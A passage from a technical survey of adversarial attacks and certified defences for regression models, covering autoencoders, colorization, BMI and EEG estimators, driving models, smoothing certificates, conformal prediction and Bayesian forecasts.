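The ℓ∞ attack does the most damage here because its limit is the loosest. It allows the perturbation (1, 1), which would exceed either of the other two limits.

For a digit with 784 pixels, the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many to check. The ℓ∞ problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time. It is closely related to MaxCut, the problem of splitting the nodes of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. Good approximations exist, but Balda and colleagues note that the computation they require grows with the sixth power of the number of inputs, so doubling the number of pixels multiplies it by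 64.

They instead use a greedy rule that starts with the longest column of J. It then adds the other columns one at a time, from longest to shortest, giving each a plus or minus sign so that it points roughly the same way as the sum so far. In the example, the rule starts with (1, 2). The other column, (2, 0), already points roughly the same way, so it gets a plus sign, and the result is the best corner, (1, 1).

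With two columns the rule always finds the best corner, but with three it can fail. If the columns are (4, 1), (0, 4) and (3, −2), it gives all three a plus sign and reaches a length of 7.62. Reversing the sign of the second column would have given 8.60. The rule chooses the second sign without using the third column and does not revise it later. Balda and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is not guaranteed to find the optimum.

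The solutions for all three norms come in pairs, η and −η, which are equally good under the linear approximation but may affect a real network quite differently. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) raises this point about a related method and recommends trying both on the model and keeping the more damaging one.

### A gradient that starts at zero

Large images make J hard to store. For an autoencoder that takes colour images of 680 by 480 pixels, it would have almost a trillion entries. Balda and colleagues therefore offer a cheaper attack, which approximates the error itself by a straight line and follows its gradient, as the fast gradient sign method does. The gradient at the clean image is

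2Jᵀ(f(x) − y)

and software can compute it without ever writing J down. The trouble is that f(x) − y is zero once the attacker has set y = f(x), so the whole gradient is zero.

The gradient at the clean image is zero whether or not the network is robust. The attacker is trying to increase the distance between the new output and the clean one. That distance is zero at the start and can't be negative, so the clean image is a minimum. Every direction that changes the output increases the distance, even though the gradient there is zero.

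The remedy is to compute the gradient at a random nearby point. For a random offset η̃, the gradient is approximately 2JᵀJη̃, which is usually not zero. In the two-input example, an offset of (0.1, 0) gives a gradient of (0.8, 0.4). Both entries are positive, so the sign method increases both inputs and reaches the best corner. An offset of (0.1, −0.1) gives (0.4, −0.6), which leads the attacker to (1, −1), where the output changes by only 2.24. Just under a quarter of random directions give this smaller change, so it helps to try several.

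In the iterated version, the attacker divides the budget into T steps of size ε/T and recomputes the gradient before each one. The algorithm allows a random offset at every step, but it is only necessary at the first, because afterwards the output has moved away from the reference. Balda and colleagues did not iterate the attack that uses the full Jacobian. After the first step, the output differs from the reference, so the term they had dropped must be included again and the simple solutions no longer apply.

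Miyato and colleagues had already encountered the zero gradient in classifiers. Their method, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), trains a classifier to keep its predicted probabilities stable around each input. They used power iteration, which finds the top eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix and rescaling the result. In the example, multiplying by JᵀJ from a start at (1, 0) raises the change in the output from 2 to 2.41 after one round and 2.54 after two, close to the maximum of 2.56. Miyato and colleagues found that one round was enough for their method to work well.

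The gradient at a random offset is one round of power iteration, apart from the rescaling, so the two attacks are more similar than they look. The ℓ2 attack can also be computed without storing J, because power iteration needs only the products of J and Jᵀ with a vector, whereas a direct eigenvalue calculation needs J itself. Khrulkov and Oseledets had already adapted power iteration to other norms in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) to look for a single perturbation that would fool a classifier on most images.

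The zero gradient is easy to overlook when writing down an attack. *Deep Image Destruction* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the clean output as the reference and gives a formula that starts from the unaltered image, where the gradient is zero. The attacks worked, so the program presumably included a step that the formula leaves out.

### Changing only a few pixels

An attacker may prefer to change a few pixels a lot rather than all of them slightly. In a grey image, the ℓ1 solution already does this, because it changes a single input. In a colour image, each pixel consists of three inputs, for red, green and blue. Balda and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into subsets, one for each pixel, and let the attacker change every input in one subset by up to ε. They use the greedy rule to choose the signs of the changes within each subset, then keep the subset that moves the output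 furthest. Three colour channels have only four sign patterns, ignoring an overall reversal, so an attacker could check them all, and the greedy rule is more useful for larger subsets.

The gradient version adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries within each pixel and changes the pixel with the largest total. This is quick, but the choice of pixel depends on the random start. If the two inputs in the example are two grey pixels, the offset (0.1, 0) gives the gradient (0.8, 0.4), so the attacker changes the first pixel and moves the output by 2, although changing the second would have moved it by 2.24.

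To change more pixels, the attacker repeats the procedure and excludes those already used. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) also produces perturbations that change few pixels, but it limits the number of non-zero entries directly. It uses a truncated form of power iteration, which keeps only the largest entries after each multiplication.

### The experiments

Balda and colleagues trained a separate network on each of three image collections. For MNIST (handwritten digits), they used an autoencoder with a compression rate of 96%, which would reduce 784 pixels to about 31 numbers. For CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), they used one with a rate of 50%. For STL-10 (larger colour photographs), they trained a colorization network using a design published by other researchers.

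They measured damage by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the output, averaged over 20 randomly selected images from each collection. In decibels, this is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

where M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. A lower PSNR means more damage, and a drop of 10 dB means that the mean squared error has grown tenfold.

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar paired each attack with a random perturbation of the same strength. For the ℓ2 attack, this was Gaussian noise scaled to length ε. For the ℓ∞ attack, a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down by ε. For the attack on T pixels, they chose T pixels at random and altered them in the same way.

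The MNIST autoencoder removed random noise from a digit but not the perturbation found by the greedy rule. Iterating the gradient attack made it stronger, though the one-step attack that used the full Jacobian remained competitive. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was robust to changes to a single pixel. When the attacker changed 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image, the output was considerably worse than when the same number of pixels were changed at random.

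The colorization network was much more sensitive. Iteration alone reduced its output PSNR by more than 10 dB, and in the example shown, the altered grey photograph is nearly identical to the original. The large gain from iteration could mean that the network is far from linear within the budget, or that a single gradient from a random starting point is a poor guide to the worst direction. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Balda and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are somewhat robust, as an earlier team that attacked them had also found, but that networks for other regression tasks may not be.

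Choi and colleagues later obtained a similar result for another colorization network, using 1,000 photographs. They attacked 16 networks for five tasks, including colorization, sharpening blurred photographs and removing noise. They also used the clean output as the reference for the output's PSNR, but divided the altered input's PSNR by the output's to get a vulnerability index. With uniform random noise, the index was close to 1, meaning that input and output deteriorated about equally. With an iterated gradient attack that changed no pixel by more than 8 out of 255, it was well above 1 for every task except noise removal.

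Because the index divides one logarithm by another, it can give the same score to networks that amplify the error by very different amounts. A network that turns an input at 40 dB into an output at 20 dB scores 2, and so does one that turns 20 dB into 10 dB, but the first multiplies the squared error by 100 and the second by only 10. The ranking of the tasks also depends on the measure of similarity. With PSNR, networks that turn horses into zebras, or paintings into photographs, looked more vulnerable than networks that increase an image's resolution. SSIM, which compares the structure of two images, reversed the order. Choi and colleagues explain that the first group tends to change textures, which viewers find less annoying than the noise that attacks produce in the second.

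### Whether the autoencoders were really sturdier

The autoencoders and colorization networks differed in design, in the images they handled and in the size of their inputs and outputs, so the comparison between them is not controlled. The experiments used one network for each collection and 20 test images, which is too few to show how much of the difference in results comes from the task.

A plausible reason, though, is that compression discards information, and much of a perturbation may disappear with it. Choi and colleagues make a similar argument about the networks that resisted their attacks, which had learned to remove anything that doesn't belong to the picture. They suggest that a colorization network, which has to supply information that its input lacks, amplifies the perturbation in the process.

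Random noise is as weak a baseline here as it was for the models of stellar spectra. An ideal linear autoencoder might keep 31 directions in the 784-dimensional space of digit images and erase the rest. Random noise spreads evenly over all 784 directions, so on average only 31/784 of its squared length, about 4%, would reach the output. An ℓ2 attacker would put the whole perturbation into one of the 31 directions that survive and beat random noise by 14 dB, even though this autoencoder never makes a perturbation larger. Beating random noise shows that the direction of the change matters, but measuring whether a network amplifies perturbations requires comparing the change in the output with the change in the input.

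An autoencoder can also seem robust because the attack on it was weak. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, studied autoencoders with ill-conditioned layers, whose weight matrices have some singular values close to zero. The gradient can shrink almost to zero as it passes backwards through these layers to the input. The attack then stops making progress even though more damaging perturbations exist.

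Their method, GRILL, measures how far the perturbation moves the output and each hidden layer. It adds up the movements of the hidden layers and multiplies the sum by the movement of the output, so that the attack can still make progress through layers with a usable gradient. This score is also zero at the unaltered image, and they too start from small random noise. On NVAE, an autoencoder with several levels of latent codes and many ill-conditioned layers, GRILL distorted the output 38% to 57% more than existing attacks did. On two of the three models with milder conditioning, it did no better than the best existing attack.

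This supports their explanation, but they measured the largest gains, those on NVAE, only against attacks on its latent codes. They did not compare GRILL with a direct attack on NVAE's output because running the decoder takes a lot of computation. They also did not test the small networks that Balda and colleagues used. For the MNIST autoencoder, a more direct check is to compute the largest singular value of its Jacobian, which shows how much a very small ℓ2 perturbation can grow. This Jacobian has only 784 × 784 entries, so it is easy to store.

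### When another colouring counts as damage

The substitution y ≈ f(x) is a bigger problem in colorization than in autoencoding, because a red car and a blue car can be equally acceptable. Suppose the car fills a fifth of the photograph. A red with the 8-bit RGB values (180, 70, 70) and a blue with the values (70, 95, 230) look almost identical in black and white. If the network colors the car red before the attack and blue afterwards, and changes nothing else, the output PSNR is about 14 dB. That score indicates heavy damage, but someone who saw only the second picture would find nothing wrong.

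In *Uncolorable Examples*, Nii, Waseda and colleagues (2025) turned the attack into a form of protection. They wanted publishers to be able to add a faint perturbation to a manga page or an old film so that nobody could colour it with AI and sell the result. Their method, PAChroma, pushes the output towards grey by minimising a standard measure of colourfulness. They chose this because pushing the output away from its clean version would not reliably spoil it, since the new colours might be just as good.

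They also reported PSNR against the clean output, so the two scores can be compared. The figures below cover two colorization networks, BigColor and DDColor, with a budget of 16 out of 255.

| Network | Perturbation | Colourfulness | Output PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigColor | none | 29.91 | – |
| BigColor | random noise | 27.06 | 22.77 |
| BigColor | PAChroma | 5.15 | 23.64 |
| DDColor | none | 36.84 | – |
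| DDColor | random noise | 39.50 | 22.42 |
| DDColor | PAChroma | 7.60 | 22.02 |

PAChroma removed about four fifths of the colour and random noise removed little or none, yet their PSNR values are almost the same. For BigColor, the noise even has the worse PSNR. This is partly because PAChroma concentrates its changes along edges, where people are less likely to notice them, so the random noise altered the input more. Some of that noise probably reached the brightness of the output. PSNR is also far worse for repainting the car than for removing most of the picture's colour. But a score that is almost the same for a grainy colour picture and a nearly grey one is a poor guide to whether an attack on colorization has worked.

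The same team later tried to measure whether colours are plausible. In *Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker*, Nii, Waseda and colleagues (2026) used other AI models to label the regions of ImageNet photographs, and recorded which colours occur in regions with each of 3,032 labels. To score a new picture, their program measures how far each labelled pixel's colour is from the usual colours for its label, adds a penalty for a wrong hue, and averages the results. A higher score means less plausible colours. The calculation needs neither the true image nor the clean output.

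With a budget of 32 out of 255, PAChroma lowered BigColor's score from 1.26 to 1.05. By this measure, the faded colours were slightly more plausible than the originals, even though the output had changed substantially, with a PSNR of about 22 dB. A new attack that aimed directly at implausible colours raised the score to 3.05, with an output PSNR of about 14 dB. The repainted car has roughly the same PSNR but would score well for plausibility.

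Balda, Behboodi and Mathar judged the new attack by the same score it maximised, so it was bound to do well. They tested it on only 40 images and left studies with human viewers for later. The score also counts a nearly grey picture as acceptable, although someone who wanted a colour picture would not, and it penalises objects whose real colour is unusual.

The colorization experiment of Balda and colleagues therefore establishes less than their conclusion suggests. It shows that a barely visible change to the input can change the network's output a lot, and much more than random noise does. This instability can be a fault in itself. If someone colours a film frame by frame, a car that switches between red and blue will look wrong even though each frame is plausible. But for a single photograph, a low PSNR doesn't show that the output from the altered input is worse than the output from the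 clean one.

A better score would measure the distance from the output to the nearest acceptable colouring, instead of to the single target y. The red car and the blue car would then both have an error of zero, and an attacker would have to push the output away from every reasonable answer. Nobody can list all the acceptable colourings of a real photograph. The plausibility score of Nii and colleagues approximates this set one pixel at a time, so a car with one red door and one blue door would still score well.

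## Predictions of a single number: body mass index and brain signals

A colorization network outputs thousands of numbers, so an attacker can change its output in thousands of directions. When a model outputs a single number, the attacker can only make it too high or too low, and has to choose which and by how much.

An attacker might try to bring the prediction into a range from L to U, if any value in a price band or weight category would benefit them equally. Or they might try to move the prediction by at least t from its original value. If the model f is nearly linear around the input x, raising its output by t takes an ℓ∞ perturbation of about t/‖∇f(x)‖₁, by the dual-norm formula for linear regression. The zero gradient that hampered Balda, Behboodi and Mathar rarely arises here, because the attacker aims at a value other than the clean output.

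### Body mass index from a photograph

Body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. The World Health Organization classifies a BMI from 18.5 to 25 as normal and 30 or more as obese. In *Fooling Computer Vision into Inferring the Wrong Body Mass Index* (2019), Levin, Meng and colleagues imagined an insurer that estimates BMI from photographs of applicants' faces. An applicant might alter the photograph to get a lower rate, or an enemy might alter it to sabotage the application.

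Their network was AlexNet, an early image classifier, with a final linear layer that returns a single number. They fine-tuned it on 7,000 photographs from corrections facilities. The attacker knows all the weights and may change any pixel, including the background. Ideally, the attacker would solve

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to L ≤ f(x + δ) ≤ U

where every pixel value in x + δ is a whole number from 0 to 255. The whole-number requirement makes this too hard to solve exactly, so Levin and colleagues rewrote the goal. A prediction lies in the range exactly when

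(f(x + δ) − (L + U)/2)² ≤ ((U − L)/2)²

The left side is the squared distance between the prediction and the middle of the range, and gradient steps can reduce it. For the normal-weight range they used, 18.7 to 24.9, the middle is 21.8 and the prediction must be within 3.1 of it. The attack starts from the unaltered photograph and stops as soon as the rounded image gives a prediction in the range. Stopping early keeps the perturbation small, although a smaller one may exist.

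Levin and colleagues attacked 2,045 other photographs from corrections facilities and 4,206 from Reddit, trying once to move the body mass index estimates into the normal range and once to move them to between 30 and 40. Most of the altered estimates ended up near the edge of the target range closest to the original estimate. In the corrections photographs, the largest change to any pixel value was about 5 out of 255.

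They also show eight faces from the Reddit collection, with original estimates from 17.38 to 31.51. Three were already in the normal range and needed no change. In the other five, no pixel value changed by more than 1, so the square of the ℓ2 norm equals the number of altered values. Moving one estimate from 25.48 to 24.01 required changing about 5,200 of the image's 154,587 values. Moving another from 31.51 to 18.76 required changing about 97,000, or 63%.

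That last estimate crossed almost the whole range. Levin and colleagues attribute such jumps to rounding. A change of less than half a unit disappears when the image is rounded, so thousands of small changes may take effect at the same step.

Editing a photograph doesn't change the weight or height of the person in it, so the true BMI stays fixed. Levin and colleagues don't discuss this, but the insurance setting makes it easy to accept. The scoring is weak because it never uses the true BMI, so an attack that happens to correct a bad estimate counts as a success. They don't report the network's error on unaltered photographs, so the results don't show how often this happened.

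### Reaction times from brain signals

Also in 2019, brain-computer interface researchers attacked models that estimate a number from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity made through electrodes on the scalp. One of their two datasets came from a driving experiment and the other from the psychomotor vigilance task, a standard test of how quickly people respond to a signal. Drowsy people respond more slowly, and the models are meant to detect this from the EEG. The researchers tried to shift the models' output by a fixed amount.

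The researchers adapted two attacks on classifiers. CW-R is based on a method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for missing the goal. To raise the output by t, an attacker can use the penalty

max(0, f(x) + t − f(x + δ))

which falls to zero once the output has moved far enough. IFGSM-R is an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. CW-R generally had the higher success rate and distorted the recordings less, but it required more computation.

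The attacks also transferred between a ridge regression and a small neural network. On the vigilance data, perturbations made for the network affected the ridge regression less than the network, but still changed the regression's output greatly. The result was similar in the other direction. Both models used recordings from the same person in these tests, so an outsider relying on transfer might first need some of the victim's EEG data.

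As with BMI, editing the input cannot change the true target, because the reaction time has already been measured. To show that the perturbations were hard to detect, the researchers compared spectrograms, which chart the strength of each frequency over time. They found no noticeable difference between the average spectrograms of the original and altered EEG recordings.

An average over many recordings can hide changes that would stand out in a single one. Most of the perturbations' energy was also between 3 and 10 Hz, a band that includes the theta rhythm, which tends to strengthen as people become drowsy. Some of the altered recordings might therefore look like those of a sleepier person. Even an ideal model would then predict the wrong reaction time, just as an ideal pricing model would misprice a house whose owner had overstated its size.

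### How the tolerance changes the success rate

When an attack has to shift the output by a fixed amount, that amount works as a tolerance, because any smaller shift counts as a failure. Suppose that an attacker tries to raise the BMI estimates for five photographs:

| Photograph | True BMI | Estimate before | Estimate after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.0 | 24.6 | 26.9 | 2.3 |
| B | 31.0 | 27.6 | 30.8 | 3.2 |
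| C | 22.0 | 22.4 | 26.1 | 3.7 |
| D | 27.0 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 1.4 |
| E | 29.0 | 29.5 | 35.0 | 5.5 |

One way to score the attack is to count the estimates that shifted by more than the tolerance. Another is to count those that were within the tolerance of the true BMI before the attack and outside it afterwards.

| Tolerance | Shifted by more than the tolerance | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|
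| 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |

The same five perturbations have a success rate of 100% or 20%, depending on the tolerance. The two columns differ because the attack made the estimates for B and D more accurate. An interval goal can be even easier to meet. For example, an attacker who wants an estimate below 25 needs a shift of only 0.2 if the estimate starts at 25.1.

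Researchers who attack self-driving cars face the same choice. *UniAda* (2026), which attacks networks that predict both steering angle and acceleration, describes a preset threshold on the change in the prediction as the normal criterion in regression. Each output needs its own threshold, because the same numerical change means different things for steering and for acceleration.

*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) set the threshold for a successful attack at a change of 0.3 in steering angle. An iterated gradient attack changed the angle by only 0.0731, while the other attacks came close to 0.3 or exceeded it. With a threshold of 0.05, the iterated attack would have counted as a success. The paper also reports success rates at other thresholds, which is more informative than a single rate because readers can apply the tolerance that matters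 to them.

*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) attacks steering angles directly, but also sorts them into left, straight and right. An expert chose the angle that separates straight driving from a turn. Sorting the angles makes a successful attack easy to define, but a tiny change that crosses the dividing angle counts as an error, while a large change within one class does not.

### Percentile smoothing

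A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given budget can move a model's output beyond a stated limit, whereas a low attack success rate shows only that the attacks that were tried failed. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) developed a certificate that works for any model that returns a number and does not require access to the model's internals.

Their method, percentile smoothing, makes many copies of the input and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every entry of each copy. It runs the model on all of them and returns the median prediction. If an attacker first changes the input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the noisy predictions on the clean input:

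Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. When ε = σ, the percentiles are Φ(−1) and Φ(1), or about the 16th and 84th. Suppose the noisy BMI estimates for a photograph have a 16th percentile of 25.1, a median of 26.0 and an 84th percentile of 27.3. An attacker with a budget of σ cannot push the median below 25.1 or above 27.3.

The model returns more than 27.3 for about 16% of the noisy copies of the clean photograph. To push the median above 27.3, an attacker must shift the copies so that this share exceeds half. In the worst case, all the inputs with predictions above 27.3 lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Since 16% of the copies lie beyond this boundary, it must be one standard deviation, σ, from the clean photograph. A shift of length σ brings the centre of the copies exactly to the boundary and leaves half of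 them on each side, so the median cannot exceed 27.3. The same reasoning gives the lower limit.

For a budget of 2σ, the limits are about the 2nd and 98th percentiles, so the interval is wider. Adding more noise allows a larger budget at the same percentiles, but tends to spread out the predictions and make the median less accurate.

Averaging the noisy predictions is the more obvious approach, but the earlier guarantee for averages depends on the full range of possible outputs. If BMI estimates can lie anywhere from 10 to 60 and the average is 26, the guarantee ensures only that an attacker with a budget of σ cannot move the average outside the range 13.6 to 45.1. This range is the same even if nearly all the noisy estimates are close to 26. If the outputs have no upper or lower limit, the guarantee gives no bound.

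Chiang and colleagues used their certificate on object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a photograph. They treated each coordinate of a box as a separate prediction. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, the limits were about the 7th and 93rd percentiles. They estimated these percentiles from 2,000 noisy copies of each image, choosing slightly more extreme values to allow for sampling error. A prediction therefore takes 2,000 times as much computation.

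Smoothing reduced the average precision of one detector, YOLOv3, from 48.66% to 31.93%. The certified precision under attack was only 4.21%. An actual attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects it found by just 1.1%, and the paper concluded that the certificate is probably far too pessimistic. The attack estimated each gradient from only five noisy copies, so its weakness may explain part of the gap.

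The certified budget is small compared with the perturbations in the BMI attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the perturbations in the five altered faces shown by Levin and colleagues have ℓ2 lengths from 0.28 to 1.22, and only one is below 0.36. A change that people would struggle to see can therefore be well outside what a certificate covers.

The interval also doesn't show whether the estimate is accurate. If the person in the photograph has a BMI of 31, an interval from 25.1 to 27.3 means that the estimate is wrong with or without an attack within the budget. A model that returned 26 for everyone would have a zero-width interval at any budget. Chiang and colleagues checked accuracy separately in their experiments. They counted a box as certifiably correct only if the worst box within the limits still overlapped enough with the one that human annotators had drawn. *Stochastic BIQA*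 (2024) applies median smoothing to programs that score image quality, where the true value is harder to define because it depends on people's opinions.

### Certificates that start from a tolerance

Percentile smoothing starts with a budget and calculates how far the prediction can move. A user who already knows what error is acceptable may prefer to start with a tolerance and calculate the budget. Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, do this for models with any number of outputs. The user sets a tolerance for each output and a probability P. If a share p of the noisy predictions on the clean input is within the tolerance, at least a share P will remain within it for any ℓ2 perturbation up to

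σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P))

If p is 97.7% and P is 84.1%, the budget is σ(2 − 1), or σ. For a model with several outputs, the certified budget is the smallest of the budgets for the individual outputs.

This formula depends only on whether each noisy prediction is acceptable, not on whether an unacceptable one is too high or too low. In the BMI example, about 68% of the noisy estimates lie between 25.1 and 27.3. With P at 50%, the formula gives a budget of 0.48σ, while percentile smoothing keeps the median in the same interval for a budget of σ. The formula's budget is smaller because its guarantee is stronger, that at least half of the individual noisy estimates will stay in the interval. The median can stay in the interval even when most of the estimates leave it, provided that some leave on each side.

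Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (2024), take a trimmed mean of the noisy predictions, discarding a fraction α from each end and averaging the rest. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary mean, and values near one half give the median. With 50 noisy predictions, each with a 90% chance of being acceptable, trimming 15% from each end gives the result at least a 94% chance of being acceptable. Trimming 20% raises this to 99%.

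They tested the method on a system that works out where a camera was from the picture it took. For two scenes in Cambridge they accepted errors of up to 5 metres, and for a third up to 1 metre. Most pictures received a certificate. The others had a negative budget, which means that too few noisy predictions were acceptable even without an attack. Many of these pictures had poor lighting or an obstructed view, and every prediction that fell off the camera's actual path had a negative budget. Instability was a useful warning of error here, although the certificate compares predictions only with the model's own clean output.

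Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, object that this output comes from the original model, while the user relies on the smoothed one. They measure the shift from the smoothed prediction instead. They also return to the ordinary mean, and avoid its weak guarantee by using the variance V of the noisy predictions and the length G of the smoothed model's gradient. The largest shift that an ℓ2 perturbation of length r can cause is then

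rG + √(V − σ²G²) · √(e^(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²)

The first term is the shift in a linear model with the same gradient. Such a model would account for σ²G² of the variance, and the second term limits how much the remaining variance could add to the shift. If the model is linear, no variance remains and the formula gives the exact shift, rG. In that case, a bound that used only the variance would be 1.3 times the exact shift at r = σ and 3.7 times at r = 2σ.

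On 100 rotated digits, with a tolerance of 10 degrees for the predicted angle, their method certified an average budget of 0.210, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing. In a separate count at a budget of 0.15, 95% of its predictions were both certified and within 10 degrees of the true angle, compared with 39% for α-smoothing.

They also certified a network that estimates age from a face, with a tolerance of six years. The average budget was 2.152, compared with 0.817 for α-smoothing, which could not certify any budget for 59 of the 100 photographs. Both results used noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, enough to obscure much of a face. A large budget could partly mean that the smoothed model has stopped responding to details in its input, so it is a good result only if the estimates remain accurate.

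The comparison is also inexact. Zhang and Frank set the "success probability" to 0.9 for both methods, but in α-smoothing this is the required chance of an acceptable output, while in their own method it is the statistical confidence in V and G. Their estimates also rely on a large-sample approximation. In a check on 100 digits, an attack within the certified budget exceeded the tolerance on two, which Zhang and Frank attribute to sampling error.

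### Intervals that cover the true value

Conformal prediction guarantees that its intervals will cover a chosen share of the true values, such as 90%. It sets aside some examples with known outputs, measures the model's errors on them, and uses those errors to decide how wide the intervals should be. Adversarial perturbations can break this guarantee by making the model's errors larger than those on the examples set aside.

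*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues, 2024) restores the coverage guarantee with verification methods, which calculate limits on a network's output over the whole perturbation budget. Its intervals covered at least the required share of true outputs in every test, including regression tasks from reinforcement learning. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) instead uses random noise, with only one noisy copy of each input, and compensates for the attack by aiming for higher coverage. With Gaussian noise, the calculation resembles the one for percentile smoothing. To keep 90% coverage against a budget of σ, the intervals must cover about 98.9% of the true values without an attack, so they may have to be much wider.

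These guarantees still assume that the perturbation leaves the true value unchanged, and they hold on average over many inputs. An insurer's intervals could cover 90% of its applicants' true BMIs but miss almost everyone in a small group. The insurer would also have to weigh and measure some applicants before setting the intervals.

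## Predictions that are probability distributions: Bayesian regression and weather forecasts

A prediction interval gives two limits, but some models return a probability distribution. A weather service might predict tomorrow's temperature as a normal distribution with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. An attacker can shift the mean, change the spread or alter the probability of a rare event. In this forecast, the chance of a temperature above 26 °C is about 0.1%. Doubling the standard deviation raises that chance to 6.7% without changing the mean.

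It is also harder to show that such a prediction was wrong. If a forecaster gives a storm a 10% chance and the storm arrives, the forecast may still have been right, because storms should follow one in ten such forecasts. An error shows up only over many forecasts, for example if storms follow half of the 10% warnings. If an attacker alters only one forecast, there is no such record to check. The correct answer is the distribution that a correct model would return for the altered input, which nobody can observe.

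### Moving the average of a Bayesian prediction

A Bayesian regression doesn't settle on a single set of weights. It uses the training data to give every possible set a probability, then averages their predictions. The result is the posterior predictive distribution. For a linear model with noise of known variance σ² and a normal prior on the weights, it is a normal distribution with

mean μ·x and variance σ² + xᵀΣx

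Here μ is the average set of weights, and the matrix Σ measures how uncertain the model still is about them.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops two attacks. In the first, the attacker chooses an average G of the predictive distribution, such as the mean or the expected profit, and a target G*, then minimises (G(x′) − G*)² within the perturbation budget. For the mean of a linear model, the dual-norm formula gives the solution. An ℓ2 budget of ε moves the mean by at most ε‖μ‖₂, and the attacker stops on reaching the target.

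Most Bayesian models have no such formula, so the attacker has to estimate the gradient from random samples. The gradient is

2(G(x′) − G*) · ∇G(x′)

and each factor needs its own samples. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 3 and a sample gives 2 or 4 with equal chance. Multiplying two independent estimates gives 9 on average, which is right, but squaring a single estimate gives 10. To estimate ∇G, Arce and his co-authors weight each sampled outcome by how quickly it becomes more likely as the input moves. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, had already faced the problem of differentiating through random samples when they attacked models that forecast stock prices and electricity consumption.

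### Moving the whole distribution

The second attack pushes the entire predictive distribution towards one that the attacker has chosen. It measures the remaining gap by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an attacker's distribution p and a model's distribution q, this is

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ) dy

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and large when q gives little probability to outcomes that are likely under p. If the model predicts a mean of 20 °C and the attacker wants 22 °C, both with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the divergence is 0.5. If the attacker wants to keep the mean and double the standard deviation, the divergence is 0.81. It also depends on the order of p and q, and swapping them in the second case gives 0.32.

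The gradient of this divergence contains a ratio of two averages over the possible weights. Estimating both averages from a limited sample makes the ratio slightly wrong on average. Arce and his co-authors correct for this with multilevel Monte Carlo, which starts from a rough estimate and adds randomly chosen corrections. Each correction is the difference between an estimate from a larger sample and the average of the estimates from its two halves. Each correction is divided by its probability of being drawn, so the average estimate equals the value an infinite sample would give.

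An attacker has much less control over the spread than over the mean. The noise variance σ² does not depend on the input, so only the second term, xᵀΣx, can change. That term reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data, so it shrinks as the training set grows. In a simulation with ten data points, most of the perturbations moved the input away from the training data, where the model is less certain. With 1,000 data points and unrelated features, even a large perturbation did not change the variance. When the two features were almost perfectly correlated, a perturbation of the same size increased it, because nearly all the data lie along a line and the model's predictions are uncertain for inputs away from that line.

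When an attack succeeds this way, the model hasn't clearly made an error. A Bayesian model should become less certain about an input unlike its training data. The damage comes from the false input, which makes a familiar case look unfamiliar.

### Wine, heating and house prices

Arce and co-authors tested both attacks on Bayesian linear regressions for three datasets: the wine quality scores that Benfield and colleagues also used, the heating needs of 768 buildings, and house values in 20,640 records from California. For the attack on the mean, the target was twice the average output in the training data. For the attack on the distribution, it was a normal distribution with twice the original mean and four times the original variance. The budgets were measured in ℓ2 distance.

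| Data | Budget | Distance of the mean from its target | Error against the true value | KL divergence from the target distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0 | 5.94 | 0.90 | 20.02 |
| Wine | 0.2 | 4.07 | 2.04 | 11.31 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 1.39 | 4.75 | 8.41 |
| Heating | 0 | 5.96 | 0.80 | 31.51 |
| Heating | 0.2 | 4.94 | 1.38 | 24.44 |
| Heating | 0.5 | 3.52 | 2.90 | 15.84 |
| Housing | 0 | 2.27 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
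| Housing | 0.2 | 0.36 | 2.31 | 0.82 |
| Housing | 0.5 | 0.025 | 2.37 | 0.89 |

The first two columns of results come from the attack on the mean and the last from the attack on the distribution. The mean moved much as the linear formula predicts. For wine, it moved about 1.9 at a budget of 0.2 and 4.6 at 0.5, or just over 9 per unit of budget. For housing, the smaller budget was enough to move the mean almost to the target, so the larger one added little to the error.

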